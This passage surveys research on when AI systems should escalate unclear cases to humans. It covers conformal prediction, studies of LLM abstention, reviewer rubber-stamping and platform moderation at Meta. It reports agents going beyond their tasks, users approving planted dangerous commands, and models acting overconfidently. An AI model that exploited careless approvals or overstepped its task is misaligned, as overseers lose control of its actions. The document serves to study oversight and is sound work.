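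Saka, who works for a legal AI company, then corrected the model's probabilities and set a separate threshold for each verdict, with a limit on the error rate among decided cases. The new system decided only 14% of cases but got 96.8% of them right, and it escalated 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong. The improvement is real but smaller than it seems, because the court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a system that always answered "violation" would have been right that often without escalating any. For the rare "no violation" cases, the error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of random trials, compared with the intended 5%. These figures come from a model that counts words and phrases, not from an LLM.

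A separate guarantee for each verdict requires enough calibration cases of each, which is a problem for the rarer verdict. With a 10% error target, the conformal formula needs at least nine cases whose correct verdict is "prohibited". With eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the system must include "prohibited" in every set to keep the guarantee.

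The guarantee also requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Changing the policy breaks this requirement. If the council starts allowing electric scooters, its old verdicts on scooter cases become wrong, and a cut-off based on them has no guarantee under the new policy. The council would have to relabel the calibration cases.

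A new kind of case breaks the guarantee too, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose no calibration cases involved drones, but 10% of enquiries now do, and the model gives the wrong verdict on all of them with high confidence. Coverage falls from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). This is a serious weakness in a detector of unclear cases, because cases that nobody considered when writing the rule are often missing from past records too.

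### When the correct verdict is contested

Conformal prediction needs a correct verdict for every calibration case. If annotators split 60/40 over a case, any single verdict matches a randomly chosen annotator at most 60% of the time, and treating the majority's verdict as correct hides this limit.

Suppose the people judging each calibration case split 60/40 in favour of "permitted", and the model always gives "permitted" a probability of 90%. If the majority answer counts as correct, every score is 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.1 and the set for each new case contains only "permitted". The system appears to be right every time, but it agrees with only 60% of the people who judged the cases.

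Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found this effect in dermatology, where experts often disagree about a skin condition. When they calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage, the prediction sets covered the experts' actual opinions about 10% less often than intended.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each calibration case in proportion to the experts' opinions. With ten draws, a 60/40 case would get about six labels of "permitted" and four of "prohibited". The method scores every label and sets one cut-off from all the scores. For 99 cases with ten labels each and a 10% target, the cut-off is the 900th smallest of the 990 scores. In the example above, about 40% of the scores would be 0.9, so the cut-off would rise to 0.9 and every case would go to a person.

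Using several labels per case weakens what Stutz and colleagues can prove, because labels drawn for the same case are not independent evidence. With one label per case, the full guarantee of 90% coverage holds, but the result depends heavily on which labels the method draws. With two or more, the proof guarantees only 80%, although coverage in their experiments stayed close to 90%. They recover nearly all of the guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data for a further correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reaches the full 90% with a different statistic.

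Even this method may leave contested cases with the model. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of cases and split 60/40 on the rest, and the model always gives the majority's verdict a probability of 90%. The majority's verdict then matches that of a randomly chosen annotator 92% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6), so the system meets a 90% target without escalating anything. With a 95% target, the cut-off rises to 0.9 and the system escalates every case, including those on which all annotators agree. If the model is equally confident about contested and clear cases, no target will separate them.

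### Guaranteed agreement with people

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use models to judge which of two summaries or chatbot answers is better. They guarantee how often a model agrees with the human majority when it gives a verdict.

One method starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the model disagrees with people on calibration cases above it. It uses this count to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before the bound exceeds the target. The bound is loose when the sample is small. Showing with 90% confidence that the model disagrees with people at most 10% of the time takes at least 22 cases, even if the model agrees with people on all of them.

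A model can decide more cases when its confidence score is better. Jung and colleagues found that models' confidence scores overestimated how often people would agree with them. To correct this, they prompt the model up to five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's past choices, and average the probabilities. For GPT-4 judging summaries, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 percentage points to 4. Each case goes first to a cheap model, Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral's confidence is too low, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's is too, which is what "escalate" means in the paper's title. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains and doesn't send the case to a person.

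The table compares their method with accepting GPT-4's answer whenever its confidence is at least the target, which would meet the target if that confidence were perfectly calibrated. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different calibration cases, aiming to meet the target in at least 90% of the runs.

| Task and method | Target agreement | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
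| Summaries, Jung and colleagues | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, GPT-4 threshold | 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers, GPT-4 threshold | 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

With a target of 80% agreement with people, the method decided 79.1% of the chatbot comparisons, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those. When GPT-4 had to judge every comparison, it agreed with people on only about 78%.

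Calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on another barely changed the results. But people had the same task for both groups, choosing the better answer, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the standard changed, as it does when a platform rewrites its policy.

The system also only partly succeeded in abstaining on contested cases. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority in the cases it declined, compared with 90.2% in those it decided. The difference is statistically significant, but annotators mostly agreed on the declined cases too. The guarantee is about matching the majority, so a firm verdict on a case that splits annotators 60/40 counts as a success if it matches the 60%.

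### Escalating when the rules give no answer

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, reject using a model's confidence to decide which cases to escalate. They write the rules as a program that can return true, false or unknown. The program decides the cases it covers. If it returns unknown, or if its rules conflict, the case goes to a model for an assessment and then to a person, who sees the assessment as a non-binding note.

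In their example, the program has already admitted one university applicant and rejected another. It has no decision for a third, who has a degree from Bologna and an English test score of 7.0, so it sends her file to an admissions officer. The officer can see that no rule covered the applicant, but couldn't tell from a confidence of 68% why the case needed attention. The program escalates the case even if the model is very confident, so it catches the cases that Chow's rule misses, where the model is sure but the rule is unclear.

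A result of "unknown" may mean that a fact is missing, that nobody wrote a rule for the case, or that the wording is vague. The system has to determine which before it can choose whom to ask. The program also won't return "unknown" for an unclear point that someone settled while writing it. If a programmer lists bicycles as vehicles, the program will apply a vehicle ban to every bicycle, whether or not the council meant to include them.

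When a model turns a visitor's message into facts for the program, it may record a cargo bicycle as a vehicle, and the program will then treat that classification as settled. Handschuh and colleagues accept a model's statement only with evidence that the rules can check, such as a quotation from the source. A quotation can prove that the visitor wrote "cargo bicycle", but not that a cargo bicycle is a vehicle. For this method to escalate the case, the program must leave the classification unknown until someone with authority supplies it.

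Handschuh and colleagues have tried this design in one demonstration run and haven't measured its accuracy or how many cases it escalates. Their design can use a model's measured precision on a particular task to decide which cases go to a person. This makes their approach closer to that of Jung and colleagues, who also test a model's confidence against human judgements before relying on it.

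## Do models escalate at the right rate, and what do the errors cost?

The agents at the simulated returns desk had no code that applied Chow's rule, so each one decided for itself when to escalate. A developer who relies on that decision needs to know how the model makes it.

### Where models switch from escalating to acting

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, which of two films someone preferred, or whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model read a case and made its prediction in one turn, then saw that prediction in a second turn and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

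The prompt included a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The hints varied widely in strength, so the researchers could fit a line showing how each model's escalation rate fell as accuracy rose. They defined the model's switch point as the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate.

The basic prompt didn't specify any costs, so no switch point was wrong in itself. But under Chow's rule, each switch point suits only a particular ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of an escalation. The last column of the table lists that ratio.

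| Model | Switches to acting at | Error cost that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

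A switch point over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its switch point. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini might find that, under the same instructions, the new model decides many cases that the old one would have escalated.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. They took the model's estimate of its own accuracy to be the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate, and that may not be true. Averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but was as much as 38 points too low on loans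 and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

### Costs, reasoning and training

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
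| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen made little use of the cost ratio until it could reason at length. The runs with longer reasoning covered only 50 cases per condition, versus 250 for the others, so their results are less precise.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in nearly every test, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

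When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model chose correctly about 84% of the time on the two tasks they tried. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. If an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, so the model should escalate at any figure in that range. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to use a reliability estimate but not to produce one, which it would have to do for a new case under an unclear rule.

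### Writing the threshold into the prompt

A company might tell the model how sure it must be before it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on short factual questions with 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training. The prompt gave a threshold and a scoring rule. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and an abstention earns 0.75. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right earns 60 points, while one that abstains on all of them earns 75.

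At that threshold, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. This was partly because they often didn't know the answers, getting only 35% to 61% right when told never to abstain. They also answered too often, abstaining on just 20% of questions on average.

Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that average to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. Two paraphrases of the scoring rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10% at the same threshold. A high escalation rate may therefore result from a phrase in the instructions, and doesn't by itself show that a model is weighing risks.

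Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. The 12 versions still barely responded to the threshold. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond in this test. But when they had to judge their own answers, the higher threshold raised their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Frontier models may do better. Moon reports that in an earlier study, four of them abstained more as the threshold rose, although all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining at thresholds of 75% and 90%. The evidence on commercial models is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100 times the reward for a right one. Yet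 *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested. These findings can both be true, because a model may abstain more on questions it is less sure of without changing its confidence cut-off when the stakes change.

If the model doesn't adjust its cut-off, the developer can apply one in code. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this using each model's stated confidence, and it improved the scores of all ten models on a set of very hard exam questions with high penalties for wrong answers. All ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was much too high. Moon first corrected a different confidence measure against questions with known answers. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, the share of questions answered then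 fell as it should, from 46% to 17% to 4%. But at the 75% threshold, a correction fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another did worse than always abstaining, so a moderation team would need to fit the correction on labelled cases from its own queue.

### Why most flagged cases are clear

False alarms far outnumbered real disputes in the Polymarket study, and the same can happen in a moderation queue. Suppose a platform has 10,000 cases, of which 300 are contested. Its detector flags 80% of the contested cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the clear ones unflagged (its specificity). It flags 240 contested cases and 970 clear ones, 1,210 in all, so only about one flagged case in five is contested. It also misses 60 contested cases.

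This is still far better than random sampling, because 1,210 random cases would include only about 36 contested ones. Suppose the model would get half of the contested cases and 1% of the clear ones wrong, and reviewers correct every mistake they see. Reviewing all the flagged cases would then prevent about 130 errors, with more than nine reviews for each error prevented. That is worthwhile if an error is twenty times as bad as a review, but not if it is only four times as bad.

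Clear cases outnumber contested ones by about 32 to 1 here, so reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few contested cases. At 99% specificity, the detector would flag 337 cases, 71% of them contested. At 90% specificity, it would flag 1,270 cases, only 24% of them contested, even with perfect sensitivity.

### What escalation does to the customer

Escalating a case has downsides beyond the reviewer's time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao. A randomly chosen group supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, and the rest dealt with every chat themselves. On standard enquiries, the agent shortened chats by 16.8% on average and didn't significantly change how often customers came back about the same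 problem within a week. Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

People took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it began. A monitoring algorithm escalated chats when an enquiry exceeded the agent's capabilities ("technical") or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful ("emotional"). Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that a person handled throughout.

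| Type of escalation | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the supervisor | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Alibaba assigned workers to groups at random, but it couldn't randomly assign chats to a type of escalation. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker, but not on how annoyed the customer later became. Emotional escalations are by definition chats that had started to go wrong, so some of their poor results would probably have occurred without escalation. The chats that nobody escalated were likely easier than average, which would make the time saved look larger than it was.

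Workers also put less effort into the emotional escalations, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. These escalations tended to come late in the chat, and the researchers suggest that workers saw little hope of rescuing those chats. Pay may have contributed to low effort in general, because workers received a quality bonus only for chats that were not eligible for the agent. But the same terms applied to all escalations, so pay can't explain the difference between types.

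Escalating an unclear rule is more like a technical escalation than an emotional one. If the result also holds for unclear rules, a person can still reach as good an outcome after the agent hands over the case, but the customer spends about a fifth longer than if a person had taken it from the start. A company should include that lost time when it estimates the cost of escalating, and it has a reason to look for unclear cases before the agent starts.

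Treated workers' ratings on the chats they handled alone rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the agent freed some of their attention. Needless escalations would take up that attention and cancel the gain.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

When four out of five flagged cases are clear, a reviewer who always accepts the model's suggestion will usually be right, so she may stop reading the cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in a separate experiment, a research firm replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

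Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure.

Cutting the number of requests doesn't necessarily help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group approved every action individually. Another first wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The second group saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 in the first, but let through about 60% of the actions outside the task, compared with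 about 40%. It let through 148 such actions in total, 133 of which participants had personally approved. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the second did worse, but fatigue from too many requests should have made the first do worse instead.

Trained people with real authority also approve requests quickly. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied more than 33,000 applications by Utah police for search warrants, which a judge must approve. Judges eventually approved 98% of them. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one in ten within a minute of opening it. After comparing review times with the length and complexity of the documents, the researchers concluded that judges had not read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. The high approval rate alone would not show this, because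 police may mostly file strong applications.

The content of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to their files. A request that reads only "Approve this refusal?" also lacks an explanation. A reviewer could judge it faster and better if it included the clause, the two readings and the fact or word that the choice between them depends on.

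*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction, moving people between tasks, and monitoring for careless approvals. A platform could monitor reviewers by inserting cases whose answers are already known, much as the firm did with its dangerous commands. It also needs such checks before it treats approvals as endorsements. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If so, even many approvals of one reading of a rule are poor evidence that reviewers think it correct.

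### What escalation buys

The calculation of nine reviews per error assumed that reviewers are always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make the same assumption in their experiment, where a prediction is correct if it matches the recorded human decision. This is reasonable for film preferences, because the model has to predict the person's own choice, but less so for toxic comments, which another group of crowd workers might have labelled differently.

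In an indeterminate case, the assumption fails completely. If the rule leaves both answers open, neither the model nor the reviewer misinterprets it by choosing one, so the probability of being right, which Chow's rule requires, is undefined. A developer could substitute the probability that the model matches the reviewer, but this produces strange results.

Suppose the head of the park council always decides against drones, and a model has learned to predict this perfectly. The substitute probability is 100%, so the model never escalates a drone case, although nobody has given it authority to ban drones. Now suppose two keepers would rule in opposite ways on skateboards, and each case goes to whichever keeper is on duty. The model can match the keeper's ruling only half the time, so it escalates every skateboard case if an error is more than twice as bad as an escalation. The visitor then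 has to wait for an answer that depends on who is working that day.

The error-cost model goes wrong in both examples because it counts more accurate answers as the only benefit of escalation. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles a human can play besides correcting errors and bias. These include justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and being accountable for it. In an indeterminate case, those other roles are the reason to escalate. The council can explain its choice on drones, answer for it at the next election and change it.

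One way to include this is to add a cost, *A*, for letting a model settle a question that belongs to someone else. Since neither answer is an error, the model's confidence no longer matters, and the system should escalate when *A* is greater than *H*, the cost of escalating. For a skateboard on a quiet afternoon, *A* may be close to zero, especially if the visitor can challenge the answer. For a refusal of unemployment benefits, *A* may be larger than any plausible cost of review.

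Someone who agrees with Dworkin or Capps that nearly every case has a right answer would keep the harm from errors in the calculation. But when competent readers disagree about the answer, there is no accepted way to measure how often the model or the reviewer is wrong, so the developer would still have to judge how much weight to give the decision-maker's authority.

Models may already treat some of these cases differently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested six models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these dilemmas, with or without a hint about accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, which elsewhere acted on most predictions that were more than 56% accurate, escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though its predictions were right 61% of the time. The researchers take the high rates as a sign that models recognise questions with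 no objectively correct answer. But models might instead escalate anything that involves deaths, and the experiment had no easy life-and-death cases to test this.

Escalation provides authority and accountability only if the reviewer has the authority and uses it. Alibaba's service workers followed standard procedures that recommended actions for common problems, so escalating a doubtful clause to them would not have produced a ruling on what it meant. A Utah judge can refuse a warrant, but if she approves it within a minute without reading it through, the police will search someone's home without the independent judgement her signature is supposed to represent.

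## How do online platforms send borderline posts to human reviewers?

Most people who review posts on a large platform have no authority to say what a rule means. They apply the company's guidance, often as employees of a contractor, while a smaller team inside the company writes and interprets the rules. An unclear post may have to pass through several stages before it reaches that team.

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted ten pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. In the caption, the user wrote that they didn't condone the words and wanted to reclaim their power. Meta, which owns Instagram, bans slurs but lets people quote them to condemn them, or use them about themselves or "in an empowering way". The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes what happened next in *Reclaiming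 Arabic words* (2022).

A well-designed system might move such a post through the stages in the table, with an outside body at the end.

| Who has the post | What sends it on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that scores posts | The score is too uncertain to act on | Doubt about the post |
| Language model with the written policy | No clause settles the case, or two clauses conflict | Doubt about the policy |
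| Front-line reviewer | Reviewers disagree, or the user appeals | Doubt about the post or the policy |
| Policy specialist | The case raises a new question or affects many people | Doubt about the policy, or the stakes |

### Choosing posts by score

A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule. Reviewers can check only some posts, and platforms often gave them the ones with the highest probabilities. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with reviewing the posts the classifier was least sure about, whose probabilities are nearest 50%.

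Researchers trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. A simulated moderator checked between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The system's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by the share of comments reviewed multiplied by the share of those that the classifier got wrong. For example, if a classifier is right 96% of the time and the moderator reviews 5% of comments, 40% of which the classifier got wrong, the system is right 98% of the time (0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40).

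The overall system consistently performed better when the simulated moderator reviewed the uncertain comments rather than the highest-scoring ones. On the Wikipedia comments, this change helped more than any change to the classifier. But the simulated moderator never made a mistake, and Kivlichan and colleagues did not test the method with real moderators.

They also warn that classifiers can be confidently wrong about reclaimed words. Suppose a classifier gives the Arabic post a 95% chance of being hateful. Every post scoring between 5% and 95% would be ahead of it in the queue, so a reviewer might never see it. The older method, which starts with the highest scores, would probably send it to a reviewer.

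Later tests of newer models are no more reassuring. Yadav found that using a commercial model's low confidence to identify the comments people disagreed about most worked no better than guessing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini sometimes greatly overestimated its accuracy on toxic comments.

### Models that read the policy

Platforms train a classifier on posts that people have labelled under the policy, not on the policy itself, so they usually have to collect new labels and retrain it when the rules change. With a language model, they can instead include the policy in the prompt each time the model classifies a post. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and some of its problems.

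Researchers at the music service Spotify had GPT-4o mini sort 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled, using versions of the same policy that differed in wording or format. The model was 78.9% accurate with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% accurate with a more concise one, but the two versions led to different verdicts on some requests.

Accuracy alone can't show how often the two versions reached different verdicts. Each was wrong about 21% of the time, so they could have disagreed on almost no requests, or on about 42% if they never got the same request wrong. A platform that compared only their accuracy might think it harmless to choose either version, although the choice would determine which users lost their posts.

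Palla and colleagues also point out that annotators used to test draft policies on hypothetical and borderline cases and report ambiguities. A platform that no longer needs people to label examples may lose this feedback, and its policy writers may come to prefer simple rules that a model can apply easily. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that moderation needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of a community's values.

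In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this work, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer writes the policy and can change it without retraining the model.

Running the model on every post would be slow and expensive. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to find content on the topic, then has Safety Reasoner, an internal version of the model, judge it. The classifiers select content because it is relevant to a risk, not because it is unclear how the policy applies.

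OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that developers include an "escalation path for manual review" where a policy is ambiguous. It also suggests that a platform apply simple rules automatically and use the model only for ambiguous cases. But the guide's basic template calls for a 0 or a 1, so a developer who copies it gets a verdict on every post, including those the policy doesn't settle. Its sample spam policy tells the model to "escalate" fraud because the stakes are high. If a case is unclear, the policy tells the model to lower the severity by one level and seek clarification, but doesn't specify whom to ask.

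The guide also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which it links to false positives and confusion. Avoiding them may make verdicts more consistent, but such words sometimes allow for cases the policy's writers had not foreseen. Removing them settles those cases in advance, which Hart warned against.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The scores are low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the model gets the verdict right under every policy in the prompt. With five policies and an independent 86% chance of being right on each, a model would score about 47% (0.86⁵).

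The tests compare the model's verdicts with fixed labels, so they don't measure whether it recognises posts that the policy leaves unclear. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include claims that don't reflect the policy it was given. Reviewers of escalated posts should therefore check the reasoning against the policy.

### Five reviews of one post

The Arabic post reached human reviewers because other users reported it. Each review went to a different moderator, and all five spoke fluent Arabic.

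| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report of nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | Report of sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | User's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | Report of hate speech | Removed again |
| 5 | User's second appeal | Removal upheld |

The moderators split three to two, although the first may have checked only for nudity. Each appeal led to another front-line review, and Meta didn't send the post to a specialist when the moderators disagreed. If Meta had escalated every post on which one reviewer reversed another, this one would have reached a specialist after the third review. A platform can apply this rule without an uncertainty score because it already has the verdicts. The rule would also escalate posts on which one moderator was careless, so its value would depend on how common those are.

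Meta didn't require the moderators to record their reasons, so it couldn't explain why they disagreed. The Oversight Board thought the post fell "unambiguously" within the exceptions. On that view, the moderators had misapplied a clear policy, possibly because their detailed guidance was available only in English.

Meta's policy required users to make their intention clear and warned that if the intention was unclear, "we may remove content". A moderator who was unsure what a user intended could therefore remove the post and still follow the policy, and so had little reason to ask anyone else.

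The post eventually reached Meta's internal team only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The team found no violation and restored the post. The Board points out that employees are less likely to come across posts that aren't in English or that come from groups with few members working at Meta.

The Oversight Board had already recommended a more reliable trigger for human review, in which users could state in an appeal that an exception applied and Meta could prioritise those appeals. According to the Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta has since let users add context to their appeals but is still assessing whether to prioritise claims of an exception. People who post abuse could also claim an exception, but the reviewer would at least know which one to check.

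That decision covers five more posts containing slurs, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. Meta had removed all five and restored them after the Board brought them to its attention. These cases show that the problem from 2021 persists, but not how often such mistakes happen, because the Board picked them.

### Fewer front-line reviewers

Meta is now giving much of the reviewers' work to AI. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models and would rely less on contractors. By June, AI did half of Meta's content review, according to a company figure cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the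 Financial Times, reported that Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that experts will still write the policies and design, train and evaluate the AI systems. People will also decide critical cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*. Both examples are critical because of their high stakes. A single post with a reclaimed slur has lower stakes than a disabled account, so it may not reach a person under that criterion, even if it is unclear whether the post breaks the rules.

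Some Meta employees say the change has made nuanced cases harder to resolve. They told the Guardian that the AI systems handle these cases poorly, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports Meta's reply that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations.

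Both accounts could be true, because an average mostly reflects clear cases. In a hypothetical example, 9,700 of 10,000 posts are clear and 300 are borderline. People get 1% of the clear posts and 30% of the borderline ones wrong, for a total of 187 mistakes. An AI system gets 0.5% and 38% wrong, for a total of about 163. That is 13% fewer mistakes, even though the system does worse on borderline posts. Meta would therefore need to publish separate results for borderline posts to answer its employees' complaint.

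### When the doubt is about the rule

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerned a case no front-line reviewer could have resolved. In early 2025, a Facebook user commented that a Kenyan politician's statement was meant for "tugeges", referring to the politician's supporters. Meta had added the word to its slur list a year earlier as an insult to Kikuyu people. Software removed the comment, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal.

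Both decisions followed Meta's guidance. The comment contained the word "tugeges", but it was unclear whether the word belonged on Meta's list of slurs. Meta defines slurs as words that inherently exclude and intimidate people because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. Many Kenyans also used "tugeges" to mock anyone who followed a politician blindly. A Kenyan government commission said in 2023 that it did not plan to ban the word, then warned in 2024 that the word was demeaning.

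Once the word was on the list, the software had no basis for flagging the comment as unclear. Handschuh and colleagues' program would have the same problem if a programmer listed bicycles as vehicles. Only the team that controlled the list could correct the error, and it reconsidered the word only after the Board asked about it. Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment in July 2025, five months after the user posted it.

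In this case, high stakes led to less human review. Meta's software can either queue a post for a person to review or remove it automatically. Because of past ethnic violence around Kenyan elections, Meta set it to remove slurs automatically well before the 2027 vote. This makes sense if a delay could lead to violence, but if Meta includes a word in its list of slurs by mistake, the software removes every post containing it until somebody appeals successfully.

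Both the Arabic post and the Kenyan comment reached the Board through users' appeals. Meta can also refer cases itself when it considers them significant and difficult, so it weighs both the stakes and doubt about the policy. It can also request a policy advisory opinion on a rule rather than a single post. In 2023 it requested one on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word for people on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated the word as praise. The Board answered in 2024 that the word has several meanings and that Meta should stop removing posts for this use alone.

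Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations and advisory opinions. It therefore remains the rule owner even when it asks an outside body what a rule should mean.

### The right to a human decision

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires all but the smallest platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions, including a refusal to remove a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A platform may still make the original decision to remove a post automatically, but it must tell the user if it did.

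This rule relies on users to complain, rather than on software to detect that a case is unclear, and many users won't bother. It guarantees that a person is involved, but that person may have no authority over the policy. The moderator who upheld the removal of the Kenyan comment, for example, had to follow the list.

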